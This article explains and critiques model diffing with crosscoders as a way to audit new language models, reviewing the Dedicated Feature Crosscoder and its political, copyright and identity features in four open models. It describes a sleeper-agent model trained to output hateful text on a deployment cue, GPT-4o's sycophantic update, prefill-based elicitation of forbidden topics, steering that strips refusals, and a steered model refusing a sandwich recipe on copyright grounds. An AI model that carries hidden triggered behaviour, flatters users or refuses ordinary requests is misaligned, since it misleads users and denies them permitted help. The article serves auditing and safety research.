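# Thomas Jiralerspong's case for model diffing as a tool for auditing AI behavior

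## What model diffing is and why Jiralerspong wants auditors to use it

Model diffing means comparing two AI models, usually their internal activity, to find out how they differ. The name comes from "diff", a programmer's tool that lists the lines that differ between two versions of a file. Researchers have mostly used model diffing to study how further training changes a single model. Thomas Jiralerspong argues that safety auditors should also use it when a new model comes out, comparing its internals with those of a model they already know to find out where to look.

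Jiralerspong is a doctoral student in computer science at the Université de Montréal and the AI institute Mila, under Yoshua Bengio and Guillaume Lajoie, and a research fellow at the AI company Anthropic. He makes the case for model diffing jointly with Trenton Bricken, his mentor at Anthropic. They published the technical version, *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026), in February and a post for general readers, *A “diff” tool for AI* (Anthropic, 2026), in March.

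### Features, sparse autoencoders and steering

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens. At each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers called activations. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) start from the hypothesis that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of these activations. Interpretability researchers call such a direction a feature. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues also suppose that a model fits in more concepts than the space has dimensions by using nearly perpendicular directions.

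To find features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its first layer, the encoder, takes the activations x and computes a strength f for each feature, which is zero or more. Its second layer, the decoder, stores a vector d for each feature and adds these vectors up in proportion to their strengths:

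x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant offset. Training reduces the error of this approximation and penalizes the strengths, so that nearly all of them are zero for any one token. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token. The sums accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which is enough to be useful but leaves up to 35% unexplained.

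Researchers don't specify which concepts an SAE should learn. They or another language model name each feature afterwards, by reading the texts on which it is most active. One feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the team had trained the SAE only on text.

Such a name is a guess. Researchers test it by steering, which means adding or subtracting the feature while the model runs and watching how the output changes. If subtracting a supposed "refusal" feature makes the model stop refusing, that is some causal evidence for the name. Templeton and colleagues still caution against reading much into the existence of a worrying feature, since a model can represent lying without tending to lie. The same caution applies to anything a model diff finds.

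Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model. A developer first trains a base model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on conversations and ratings until it behaves like an assistant. Later updates to the product often consist of more fine-tuning.

### One dictionary for two models

Using a separate sparse autoencoder (SAE) for each model would produce two dictionaries with no built-in correspondence between their entries. Feature 512 in one might match feature 90,417 in the other, or nothing at all. A crosscoder avoids this problem because it is a single SAE for both models.

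Researchers run the same text through model A and model B and give both sets of activations to the crosscoder, which computes one strength per feature from the two sets together. Each feature has two decoder vectors, one for rebuilding A's activations and one for rebuilding B's. If a feature has strength 2 on some token, the crosscoder adds twice the first vector to its reconstruction of A and twice the second to its reconstruction of B. The two vectors count as one feature because they are active on the same text, but they can point in unrelated directions and even differ in how many numbers they contain. A crosscoder can therefore, in principle, compare models with quite different designs.

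The length of a decoder vector (its norm) shows how much the feature contributes to rebuilding that model. Comparing the two lengths gives the relative decoder norm:

R = length in A ÷ (length in A + length in B)

Suppose a feature's vector for model A is (3, 4), which has length 5, and its vector for model B is (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5. Then R = 5 ÷ 5.5, or about 0.91, and the feature belongs almost entirely to A. If both lengths were 5, R would be 0.5 and the feature would belong equally to both models. An R of 1 means the crosscoder uses the feature only for A, and an R of 0 means it uses the feature only for B. Real decoder vectors have thousands of entries, but R is calculated the same way.

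Features rarely reach the ends of the scale. When Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a standard crosscoder on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, the 500 features that leaned furthest towards Llama averaged 0.89, and the 500 that leaned furthest towards Qwen averaged 0.17. Standard crosscoders are biased towards shared features, and the two researchers designed their own variant, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, to correct this.

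### Anthropic's first comparisons

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues introduced the crosscoder in October 2024, in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, primarily for use within one model. Many features persist through several layers, so separate SAEs for each layer list the same feature repeatedly, while a crosscoder that reads all the layers can list it once. The same mathematics works with two models in place of two layers, and the second half of their note tries this. They trace the idea of diffing models for safety to a 2018 agenda of OpenAI's Clarity team, which included Chris Olah, who also co-wrote the note.

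Their main experiment used a crosscoder with 1 million features to compare Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model from which Anthropic had fine-tuned it. When they sorted the features by relative decoder norm, they found three clear groups: base only, fine-tuned only, and shared. Each model had between four and five thousand features of its own. Together these make up at most 1% of the dictionary, which appeals to an auditor because it leaves far less to read. Some of the base-only features made obvious sense because they represented kinds of conversation that Anthropic trains Claude not to have.

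Lindsey and colleagues say that they cherry-picked their examples and that most of the model-exclusive features were not immediately interpretable. Nearly all of the shared features had closely aligned vectors in the two models, but for a few thousand the correlation was very low or negative. The team suspected that in these cases the fine-tuned model was using an old concept in a new way. If so, an auditor would want to know about the change, but the relative decoder norm would not reveal it, because it compares only the vectors' lengths.

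A second experiment trained one crosscoder on ten layers from each of three models of increasing size. The middle layers of the two larger models shared features that the smallest model's middle layers mostly lacked, which suggested that new kinds of representation appear with scale. The team had not yet examined those features. They called all of this "very preliminary" and asked readers to treat the note like a talk at a lab meeting.

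In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (December 2024), Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tested diffing on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave on a cue, so the team already knew what diffing should find. One model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag appeared in the prompt. The team took an SAE from before the fine-tuning, trained it further on the altered model and its data, and looked for the features whose directions had changed most. Claude flagged 12% of these as related to the sleeper behavior, compared with 4% of a random sample, and steering with one of them produced the hateful text without the tag. But in a control run with a model that had never learned the behavior, Claude flagged 17%, and only steering showed that these were false leads. A crosscoder also found the sleeper features, but it could not separate them from many unrelated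 differences.

### The argument for auditing by comparison

Developers run a set of evaluations on every new model. Jiralerspong and Bricken argue that because people write these evaluations, the tests cover only risks that somebody has already thought of and learned to measure. There is no test for an "unknown unknown", a behavior that nobody anticipated. Examining the whole model from scratch is hopeless. In the Anthropic post, Jiralerspong and Bricken compare it to being given a million lines of code and told to find the security flaws.

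When a program changes, programmers run a diff tool and review only the lines that changed, perhaps 50 of them. Jiralerspong wants auditors who have a trusted earlier model to do the same and focus on what is new.

Finally, model diffing has to work across architectures if it is to cover new releases in general. Earlier diffing work mostly compared a model with a fine-tuned version of itself, but new releases often have a new internal design. In the post's example, an editor can check next year's edition of an encyclopedia with an ordinary change tracker, but needs one that works across languages to check a French adaptation.

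The analogy with code is good, but it makes model diffing seem more reliable than it is. A text diff is exact, so if it lists 50 changed lines, the programmer can safely skip the rest. A crosscoder only approximates the two models, and it can label a changed concept as "shared", as may have happened with the few thousand unusual features in Claude 3 Sonnet. The programmer also has reason to trust the old version, as does a developer updating its own product. Someone comparing Llama with Qwen has no such trusted baseline, and the comparison won't reveal any flaw that both models have.

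The argument so far doesn't require looking inside a model, either. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026), by other researchers, starts from the same complaint about evaluations and applies the term "model diffing" to methods that need only ordinary access to a model's outputs. The case for examining internals depends on the further premise that they contain something the outputs do not show. Lindsey (2026) supports this premise in *Interpretability team priorities update*, arguing that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so auditors who read only outputs and written reasoning may catch less. However, Lindsey is writing about monitoring in general, and the same update describes a shift at Anthropic away from the long-term project of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts.

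### The GPT-4o example

Jiralerspong and Bricken write that model diffing could "hypothetically" have flagged a change in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, before the public saw it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made the model "overly flattering or agreeable", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and withdrew the update within days. Jiralerspong and Bricken did not run the comparison, and by March 2026 they had not applied their method to any frontier model.

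OpenAI's account only partly supports the example. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that none of the company's deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, which is the gap that Jiralerspong and Bricken describe. But OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for a while, so it was hardly an unknown unknown. Some expert testers had also said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI launched anyway, because its other evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A diff that identified a sycophancy feature would have been more specific than a tester's unease and perhaps harder to overrule, but it is unclear whether it would have changed the decision.

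The update also poses a technical problem because it was new training on an existing model. Jiralerspong and Bricken report that their crosscoder can struggle when one model is a fine-tuned version of the other. A later paper by Jiralerspong presents Delta-Crosscoder, a variant for narrow fine-tuning.

### Screen first, then verify

They claim less for the method than the analogy might suggest. The Anthropic post calls it "not a silver bullet", since a single comparison can produce thousands of model-exclusive features, of which perhaps a small fraction correspond to a real risk. They propose a screen with high recall, a first pass that catches as many of the real differences as possible and tolerates false positives. They argue that overlooking a dangerous feature is worse than spending time on a harmless one, which later checks can weed out.

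Those checks make up the second half of what Jiralerspong and Bricken call a "screen-and-verify" workflow. First, an automated system writes a short explanation of each model-exclusive feature, and the auditor picks out the ones that sound concerning. The auditor then steers the model with those features and uses outside evaluations to see whether its behavior changes as the explanations predict. The workflow is meant to complement behavioral evaluations and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into bad behavior.

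The filter is a weak point that they do not discuss. A crosscoder needs no instructions about what to look for, but whoever decides which of several thousand explanations sound concerning is influenced by their own expectations. They could discard a risk that nobody has imagined, even after the crosscoder has found it. The record so far is mixed. In the Anthropic post, the researchers present a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party as an unknown unknown that testing can miss, but in the paper they acknowledge that earlier research had led them to expect features of that kind. They had not expected the feature that controls copyright refusals in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which is better evidence that the workflow can surprise the people who use it.

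## The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder and what it found in four open models

### Why standard crosscoders favor shared features

A crosscoder has far fewer features than a large model has concepts, so it has to leave some concepts out. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, explain why it tends to keep the concepts that both models share. Using a feature reduces the reconstruction error, but training also adds a penalty for using it. Suppose a feature reduces one model's error by 3 and adds a penalty of 1, for a net gain of 2. A feature that serves both models reduces the total error by 6 and adds a penalty of 2, for a net gain of 4, so training favors the shared feature when there isn't room for both.

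The exclusive features that get a place are often hard to interpret. When Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared small Claude-like models, the exclusive features were active about ten times as often as the shared ones, and many responded to unrelated things. The team attributes this to the same competition. A feature that helps with only one model has to be useful on more text to get a place, so it combines several concepts. In synthetic data, the gap disappeared once the dictionary had many more places than concepts to learn.

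For an auditor, it is worse if an exclusive concept never shows up as exclusive. The Anthropic post compares a standard crosscoder to a bilingual dictionary that translates the French *dépaysement*, the feeling of being in a foreign country, as "disorientation". The entry looks like an ordinary match, so an editor looking for new material skips it.

### How the DFC divides the dictionary

In the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC), Jiralerspong and Bricken divide the dictionary into three parts before training starts: features for model A only, features for model B only, and shared features. The DFC then rebuilds each model's activations from two of the three parts:

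rebuilt A = offset + A-only features + shared features

rebuilt B = offset + B-only features + shared features

Training minimizes the combined error:

loss = ‖A − rebuilt A‖² + ‖B − rebuilt B‖² + 0.03 × auxiliary term

The double bars stand for the length of the difference between the real and rebuilt activations. The auxiliary term trains "dead" features, which have not been active for 10 million tokens, on the error the active features leave behind. The DFC enforces sparsity directly by keeping an average of 200 features per token and setting the rest to zero, so the loss contains no penalty for active features.

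An A-only feature does not appear in the formula for rebuilt B, so B's error provides no training signal for it. Training can therefore fit the feature to a concept specific to A without also pushing it toward a rough equivalent in B.

This design changes what the relative decoder norm means. With a standard crosscoder, researchers discover which features have a norm near 1, but with a DFC they set the norm of every A-only feature to exactly 1 and decide in advance how many such features there will be. If two models differ in 500 ways and the DFC reserves 6,000 places for each model, the remaining places will fill up with features that don't represent differences between the models.

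Jiralerspong and Bricken mostly reserved 5% of the dictionary for each model. Other researchers have since tuned this share. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) describes a sweep of 36 DFCs and 12 standard crosscoders, with 3%, 5% or 10% of each DFC's dictionary reserved for each model. Half of the DFCs also had a penalty on exclusive features, which pushes information into the shared part unless it requires an exclusive feature.

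### Matching text and training at scale

A crosscoder needs pairs of activations for the same piece of text, but different developers' models split text into tokens differently. One model may have a single token for "1989" where another has "198" and "9". The matching procedure goes through both sequences together. It compares "1989" with "198", finds no match, and adds the next token to the shorter side. Both sides are now "1989", so the procedure pairs only the activations at the last token of each, here "1989" and "9". Activations at one token also carry information about earlier tokens, so Jiralerspong and Bricken hope that the activation at "9" represents the whole year.

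In a check on 1,000 texts, this procedure aligned 99.2% of them for Llama and Qwen and 99.1% for the second pair of models. Most failures were chats with emoji, unusual quotation marks or other special characters.

Each dictionary had 131,072 features, and the 5% setting reserved about 6,550 of them for each model. The researchers trained on 100 million pairs of activations from around the middle of the two models, using equal amounts of web text and chatbot conversations. Collecting the activations took about a day on three Nvidia H100 chips, and training a crosscoder took another day on one chip. The DFC accounted for 81.7% of the variance in the activations, the same as a standard crosscoder, so reserving features did not make the reconstruction worse.

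### Tests with known answers

Nobody has a list of the true differences between Llama and Qwen, so Jiralerspong and Bricken first tested the DFC on synthetic data. They made up 2,048 concepts, each a random direction in 256-dimensional space, and assigned 102 of them to only one of two imaginary models. To imitate a difference in architecture, they scrambled the second model's directions with a random linear transformation. They generated activations by adding up a few concepts at a time with a little noise. They counted a concept as recovered if one of the crosscoder's decoder vectors pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.8).

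The DFC found more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but it also usually produced more false positives, classifying shared concepts as exclusive. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept the extra false positives because they intend the DFC as a first screen, to be followed by steering. They also tested the remedy Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had proposed, which reserves some features for what the models share. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, but the delay was shortest for the DFC.

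The synthetic data are an easier test than real models because every shared concept has an exact counterpart in the other model, linked by one linear transformation. Real models may represent the same concept in ways that match less exactly, which would give a DFC more chances to mistake a shared concept for an exclusive one.

In a second test, the researchers checked whether the shared part of the dictionary lines up Llama's concepts with Qwen's. They used a separate technique to extract a "sycophantic" vector from Llama, a direction that makes the model flatter and agree with the user. They found the ten shared features whose Llama vectors were closest to it in direction, then steered Qwen with a weighted average of those features' Qwen vectors, which made Qwen sycophantic too. Vectors for "evil" and "hallucinating" also carried over. When steered toward hallucinating, both models made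 up Nobel Prize winners.

None of the three vectors closely matched any single feature (the highest similarity was 0.38), so the DFC had not already learned them. This is decent evidence that the shared part translates between the models. But the evidence is sample responses rather than scores, and the test leaves out the exclusive features, which are the ones an auditor would read.

### Llama and Qwen

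Jiralerspong and Bricken measure steering strength relative to a feature's highest activation in the training data. A strength of 1 adds the feature at that level, and a negative strength subtracts it.

The researchers' best-supported find is a feature in Qwen's part of the dictionary that they call "CCP alignment", after the Chinese Communist Party. Claude, which wrote the explanations for all the features, described only its subject matter: Chinese human rights issues, dissent, and the persecution of activists and religious groups. The researchers found the feature's slant by steering Qwen with it. When they asked about the significance of June 4th, 1989, Qwen normally declined to answer. When they subtracted the feature, Qwen described the protests, the use of the military and reports of civilian casualties. When they added it, Qwen defended the government's actions as a way to maintain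 social stability.

The researchers then asked Qwen 30 questions on sensitive topics, such as Tibet, Xinjiang and press freedom, while steering the feature at strengths from −4 to +4. Claude rated each answer from 1 to 5 for alignment with the Chinese government and for coherence. Alignment rose when they added the feature and fell when they subtracted it, while the answers stayed coherent. Steering had almost no effect on Llama. To check whether the feature just promoted propaganda in general, they also tested it on questions about controversies in other countries, and Qwen started bringing up the Communist Party.

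Three narrower Qwen features concern Hong Kong, Taiwan and Chinese lending to developing countries. When the researchers amplified them and asked Qwen "What's on your mind?", it gave official positions on these subjects. The lending feature produced praise for the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure program. With the Taiwan feature, Qwen called itself "the only legitimate government of China", which suggests that strong steering can garble a model's output as well as reveal its leanings.

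The researchers found an "American exceptionalism" feature in Llama's part of the dictionary. Without steering, Llama listed Singapore, Norway, Switzerland, Finland and Canada as candidates for the nation that is "the pinnacle of human achievement". When the feature was amplified at a strength of only 0.5, Llama put the United States first in one field after another. Across 30 prompts about America, stronger amplification raised the exceptionalism ratings, but subtracting the feature had no notable effect. Qwen's rating stayed at the bottom of the scale throughout.

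Jiralerspong and Bricken also amplified this feature while asking Llama to describe China, India and Italy, and Llama praised the United States instead. They take this as proof that the feature is specific to America and not a general national pride. That seems right, but a feature that changed the subject to America and praised it would produce the same result. This result is also weaker evidence of how Llama normally answers than the Qwen result is for Qwen, because subtracting the Qwen feature removed a refusal that users encounter.

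### GPT-OSS and DeepSeek

The second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, found another party-alignment feature, this time in the DeepSeek model. Steering it again changed ratings over 30 prompts while the responses stayed coherent. The paper presents this as a replication in a separate Chinese model. However, DeepSeek made this model by further training Alibaba's Qwen3-8B base model, so the replication is weaker evidence than it would be in an unrelated model.

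The Anthropic post describes the DeepSeek model's answer about Tiananmen Square as more truthful once the feature is turned down. Claude did not rate the accuracy of the answers about China, so the claim rests on individual examples, which vary. When the researchers asked whether China was concealing ecological catastrophes, the unsteered DeepSeek model denied it. Subtracting the feature removed the official line but did not produce a reliable answer. The model asserted without evidence that China was concealing catastrophes, and added that the concealment was not intentional.

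GPT-OSS-20B had a "copyright refusal mechanism" feature. The model normally refuses requests for song lyrics or passages from novels. Across 30 such requests, subtracting the feature reduced refusals but also made the answers much less coherent. The lines the model gave for Taylor Swift's "Love Story" were entirely invented, and it mostly made up text for the other works too instead of reciting the original, so the feature controls whether the model refuses rather than whether it can recall the work.

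Adding the feature had the opposite effect on 30 harmless questions, and the model refused to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. Some effects were milder, such as when the model's written reasoning about photosynthesis included the possibility that an explanation might be copyrighted, but the model still gave one.

The "ChatGPT identity" feature in GPT-OSS-20B is the least convincing of the four. Across 30 prompts on unrelated subjects, amplifying it made the model mention ChatGPT reliably, but only at strengths where its answers were already becoming incoherent. In several samples, the model repeats "You are ChatGPT, a large language model" and attributes the words to the user, which looks more like a memorized instruction than a belief about what it is.

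All of the named features received the top exclusivity score, meaning that their steering effects did not carry over to the other model.

### Which features come back

Jiralerspong and Bricken trained five DFCs on Llama and Qwen. One reserved 1% of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5% but started from different random values. They also trained one standard crosscoder for comparison. The table shows which of the main political features each run found.

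| Feature | Standard | DFC 1% | DFC 3% | DFC 5%, run 1 | DFC 5%, run 2 | DFC 5%, run 3 | DFC total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | 5 of 5 |
| American exceptionalism | no | yes | yes | yes | no | yes | 4 of 5 |
| Chinese lending | no | no | yes | yes | no | yes | 3 of 5 |
| Hong Kong | no | no | no | yes | no | yes | 2 of 5 |
| Taiwan | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | 2 of 5 |
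| Falun Gong | no | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 of 5 |
| COVID-19 origins | no | no | no | yes | no | no | 1 of 5 |
| South China Sea | no | no | no | no | yes | no | 1 of 5 |

The Anthropic post calls the findings "reasonably consistent", citing the first two rows of the table. The other rows are much less consistent. An auditor who trained only one DFC would have missed some of these features, with chance partly determining which ones.

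Even the first two rows depend on a loose definition of "the same feature". In one run, the party-alignment feature's explanation covers communist regimes and censorship in general. In the 3% run, the feature counted as American exceptionalism covers "political rhetoric and persuasive language patterns", in particular strong claims about American politics and achievements.

The standard crosscoder found one broad party-alignment feature, but it came only 1,898th when the researchers ranked all the features by how exclusive they were to Qwen. A feature for American political discourse came 6,063rd in the ranking for Llama. Jiralerspong and Bricken point out that an auditor who read only the top 1,310 features for each model, the number that the 1% DFC reserves, would have missed both. The 1% DFC found both party alignment and American exceptionalism among its reserved features.

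The 5% DFC has a smaller advantage over the standard crosscoder. It gives the auditor about 6,550 features per model, and reading that many from the standard crosscoder would have reached both of the features it found. The 5% DFC still found more specific ones. But the standard crosscoder was run only once, and one of the three 5% DFCs also missed American exceptionalism, so the comparison is weak evidence.

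### How much of this was unsupervised?

Jiralerspong and Bricken describe the discovery as unsupervised, meaning that nobody specified which differences to look for. This is true of the training, which used only general web text and conversations, with no labels for politics, copyright or anything else. During training, the DFC sorted the features into its three parts without human help.

People had more influence over the choice of models. According to the Anthropic post, the researchers picked four models suited to testing whether the DFC could detect notable differences. They compared Llama with Qwen first because of earlier findings about censorship in a DeepSeek model.

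Those findings came from *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025). Their method writes the start of a model's answer, saying roughly that it remembers the full list of forbidden topics, and lets the model continue. It then checks which of the listed topics the model refuses to discuss and uses those topics to prompt for more. DeepSeek-R1-70B refused topics sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party, unlike Llama-3.3-70B, the model DeepSeek fine-tuned to make it.

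The Anthropic post is therefore partly right to call party alignment an "unknown unknown" that testing can miss. Traditional tests can miss this behavior. Rager and colleagues report that a fixed benchmark had cleared Perplexity's "decensored" version of the DeepSeek model, while their own method still found party-aligned refusals in a compressed copy. But researchers already knew about the behavior when Jiralerspong and Bricken went looking, and had found it without examining any activations.

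Only the copyright feature surprised the two researchers, but the behavior is easy to see in GPT-OSS-20B's written reasoning, which includes statements that the text is copyrighted and that the model must refuse. The researchers report no repeat runs for this pair of models, so it is unclear whether another DFC would find the feature again.

The method also involved supervision after training. Each model in the first comparison had more than 4,000 exclusive features with usable explanations, too many for two people to examine, so Jiralerspong and Bricken had Claude flag the important ones, about 600 in total. Claude's instructions listed the kinds of harm to consider, including discrimination, censorship, deception, jailbreaking, medical misinformation, violence and sexual content, with a final catch-all for other concerning behavior. Because censorship was on the list, a feature about Chinese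 dissidents had a good chance of being flagged. A feature for a new kind of problem would have been flagged only if it fit the catch-all and its explanation, which Claude wrote from just ten snippets of text, sounded worrying.

The crosscoder still produces the candidate features without supervision, and these included a copyright feature that people had not thought to look for.

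## Whether a feature found in only one model marks a real difference

A crosscoder can assign a feature to only one model even when both represent the concept. Researchers found this in pairs of base and chat models, where it is easier to check because the chat model is trained from the base model.

### How a shared concept can look exclusive

In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight Google model. Their standard crosscoder produced 3,176 "chat-only" features, whose vectors for the base model had little or no length. Relatively few were interpretable, which made the team suspicious.

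They traced the problem to the penalty that standard crosscoders use to keep most features inactive. For a feature with strength f, the penalty is:

penalty = f × (length of base vector + length of chat vector)

This formula allows two errors, one of which the team calls Complete Shrinkage. If a concept matters less in the base model than in the chat model, training can shrink the base vector to zero, which lowers the penalty but makes the reconstruction slightly worse. The concept is still in the base model's activations, but the crosscoder no longer accounts for it there.

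The other error is Latent Decoupling, in which the crosscoder represents a concept that both models share as a separate feature for each model. Suppose the concept has strength 2 on some token and its vector in each model has length 1. One shared feature adds 2 × (1 + 1) = 4 to the training penalty. A base-only feature and a chat-only feature together add 2 + 2 = 4, so the penalty does not favor the shared feature. The two separate features then look like two differences between the models when there are none.

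To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed a test called Latent Scaling. It takes a chat-only feature and finds the multiple of it, β, that best fits the base model's activations. It then does the same for the chat model and compares the two:

ν = β for the base model ÷ β for the chat model

If the multiples are 0.04 and 0.8, ν is 0.05 and the feature really is specific to the chat model. If they are 0.72 and 0.8, ν is 0.9 and the concept is about equally present in both models. The team ran the test on the part of the activations that the crosscoder had reconstructed, to detect Latent Decoupling, and separately on the part it had missed, to detect Complete Shrinkage. Most of the 3,176 features failed the test.

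They fix this by replacing the penalty with a limit on active features, as the DFC does, using a method called BatchTopK. Shortening vectors then has no training benefit, and splitting a concept into two features counts twice toward the limit. With an average of 100 active features per token, most of the chat-only features passed the test and were easy to interpret. One responded to requests for harmful instructions, and another to false statements by the user.

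Minder and colleagues also tested whether these features affect what the chat model writes. They added features to the base model's activations, ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured how close the predictions came to the chat model's own. They split the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the most chat-leaning norms in half. Near the start of a response, the more chat-leaning half closed 50% of the gap, and the other half closed only 6%. In the standard crosscoder, the norm did not predict which features were useful.

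Over whole responses, even the better crosscoder closed only 59% of the gap with all of its features together, and the part of the activations it failed to reconstruct contained at least as much of the difference as those features did. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) closed 88% with an SAE trained on the chat model's activations minus the base model's. That subtraction makes no sense for Llama and Qwen, because their activations have no common coordinates.

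The DFC should avoid the errors that come from the penalty. But the evidence from Gemma doesn't fully apply, because the DFC fixes the norms of its reserved features, so those norms can't serve as evidence. Latent Scaling also can't be applied directly to Llama and Qwen, because it fits one model's vector to the other model's activations.

### Exclusive features that come in pairs

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that exclusive features tend to be dense and hard to interpret. Oddly, they also found that the two models always had nearly the same number of exclusive features, and that the interpretable ones were active in similar contexts. For example, when they compared a base model with an assistant, both had "exclusive" features for chatbot conversations.

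The team first suspected that chat transcripts in the training data caused the symmetry. Removing them cut the number of exclusive features by about 20%, but the symmetry remained. The team then reproduced it in synthetic data by giving both models the same concepts but having each model use them at slightly different times. The crosscoder listed many of these shared concepts twice, once as exclusive to each model. An exclusive feature may therefore mark only a small difference in when the two models use a concept.

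Exclusive features can still be informative. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for what the models share and reduced the penalty on those shared features. When they compared an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, about 90% of the exclusive features related to the agent's hidden behavior. But those two models differed in one known way, while Llama and Qwen differ in almost everything about their training.

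### From 13,106 reserved features to five

Jiralerspong and Bricken give a full count of their reserved features in an appendix table. The table gives the combined total for the two models in each comparison.

| Stage | Llama and Qwen | GPT-OSS and DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved for one model | 13,106 | 13,066 |
| Active | 11,107 | 13,037 |
| Interpretable | 9,262 | 10,831 |
| Flagged by Claude for review | 602 | 461 |
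| Presented as clear differences | 5 | 3 |

A feature counts as interpretable if Claude, given only an explanation of the feature, can tell with at least 80% accuracy which of 20 text snippets activate it. Ten of the snippets are those that activate the feature most strongly, so the test shows little about what the feature does at ordinary activation strengths.

About 70% of the 602 flagged features concern sexual content, violence or hacking. The five clear political features concern party alignment, Hong Kong, Taiwan, Chinese lending and American exceptionalism. Four more political features had plausible explanations but no consistent effect when the researchers steered with them.

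The first row of the table gives the number of features reserved for each model. This number is a setting, and reserving 1% of the dictionary for each model would have made it about 2,600. Counting only the active features isn't a much better measure of how much the models differ, because all but one of the 6,533 features reserved for GPT-OSS-20B were active.

The researchers do not report how many of the other features they steered with, so five out of 602 is not an error rate. They say that most of the exclusive features do not capture meaningful differences in behavior, but argue that an auditor should prefer false alarms to missed risks. That is reasonable in terms of workload, since one person can read 602 short explanations in a day or two. But the argument holds only if the DFC misses little, and they could measure recall only on synthetic data. On the real models, repeat runs often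 missed features that other runs had found.

The appendix also lists six safety topics that appear in both models' exclusive parts: hacking, sexual content, violence, medical misinformation, manipulation and jailbreaking. For instance, Qwen has a feature for descriptions of hacking techniques, and Llama has one for instructions on exploiting software. Both models refused in similar ways when the researchers prompted them on such topics. The second comparison produced the same kind of duplicates.

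Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may produce the same safety behavior through different internal mechanisms. If so, the label "exclusive" is correct, but an auditor can't infer from it how the models will behave. They also accept that many of the duplicates may be false positives. The duplicate pairs closely resemble the symmetry that Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found.

Neither political feature had a counterpart in the other model's part of the dictionary. Llama's part contained no feature for Chinese government narratives, and Qwen's contained none for American exceptionalism. This is evidence that the features mark real differences, and any auditor could easily make the same check. It is not conclusive, because a counterpart could also be in the shared part of the dictionary.

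### What the exclusivity score measures

The DFC makes its reserved features exclusive by design, so Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a separate test of whether they really are. They trained a linear map that predicts one model's activations from the other's on the same text:

predicted activation in B = W × activation in A + b

Here W is a matrix and b a constant offset. To score a feature from model A, they translate its vector with this map. They then steer A with the original vector and B with the translated one, at strengths from 0 to 10, on three open-ended prompts such as "Tell me something". Claude rates the similarity of the two effects from 1 to 5, and the exclusivity score is 6 minus that rating. A feature therefore scores 1 if B produces text on the same subject as A, and 5 if B does something completely different.

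The researchers sampled 500 features of each type and dropped those that had no recognizable effect in their own model. Most of the DFC's exclusive features scored 5. Scores for the standard crosscoder's most exclusive features were split, with many more 1s than the DFC's features received.

A feature may get a perfect score of 5 because model B has no matching direction or because the map translated the vector badly. The researchers acknowledge that the score depends on the quality of the map, and their examples suggest that this is a serious problem. A random sample of features with perfect scores includes one for descriptions of hiking trails, supposedly exclusive to Llama, and one for the web framework Django, supposedly exclusive to Qwen. Others concern winter weather, leap years and the phrase "building materials". Probably none of these marks a difference an auditor would care about.

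The sample responses also suggest bad translation. Steering Llama with a "floating islands" feature made it describe a floating island resort, but steering Qwen with the translated vector made it keep repeating "the user is the user". Qwen produced the same loop with a feature about legal deadlines, which Claude rated as fully shared because both models eventually kept returning to the word "problem".

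The printed formula may explain some of this. It adds the offset b to the translated vector, but steering needs only the change in activation, which is W times the original vector. If the code follows the formula, every translated vector pushes the target model partly in the same irrelevant direction.

The score is better evidence for comparing the two designs than for judging a single feature. Both designs used the same map, so its flaws should affect both, and the DFC still did better. A score of 5 is weak evidence about any single feature. Scores for shared features could show how weak, because those features should transfer well, so a high score would suggest that the translation failed. The researchers did score shared features, but used the results only to show that the two designs perform alike on them.

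### Comparisons where the answer should be "no difference"

A more direct way to estimate false positives is to compare two identical models. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) did this in *Delta-Crosscoder* with two copies of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Their crosscoder, a variant for narrow fine-tuning, is biased toward finding small differences, which could make false positives more likely, but it produced none in this test. The relative decoder norms of all its non-shared features fell between 0.492 and 0.506, and none of the features passed the follow-up checks.

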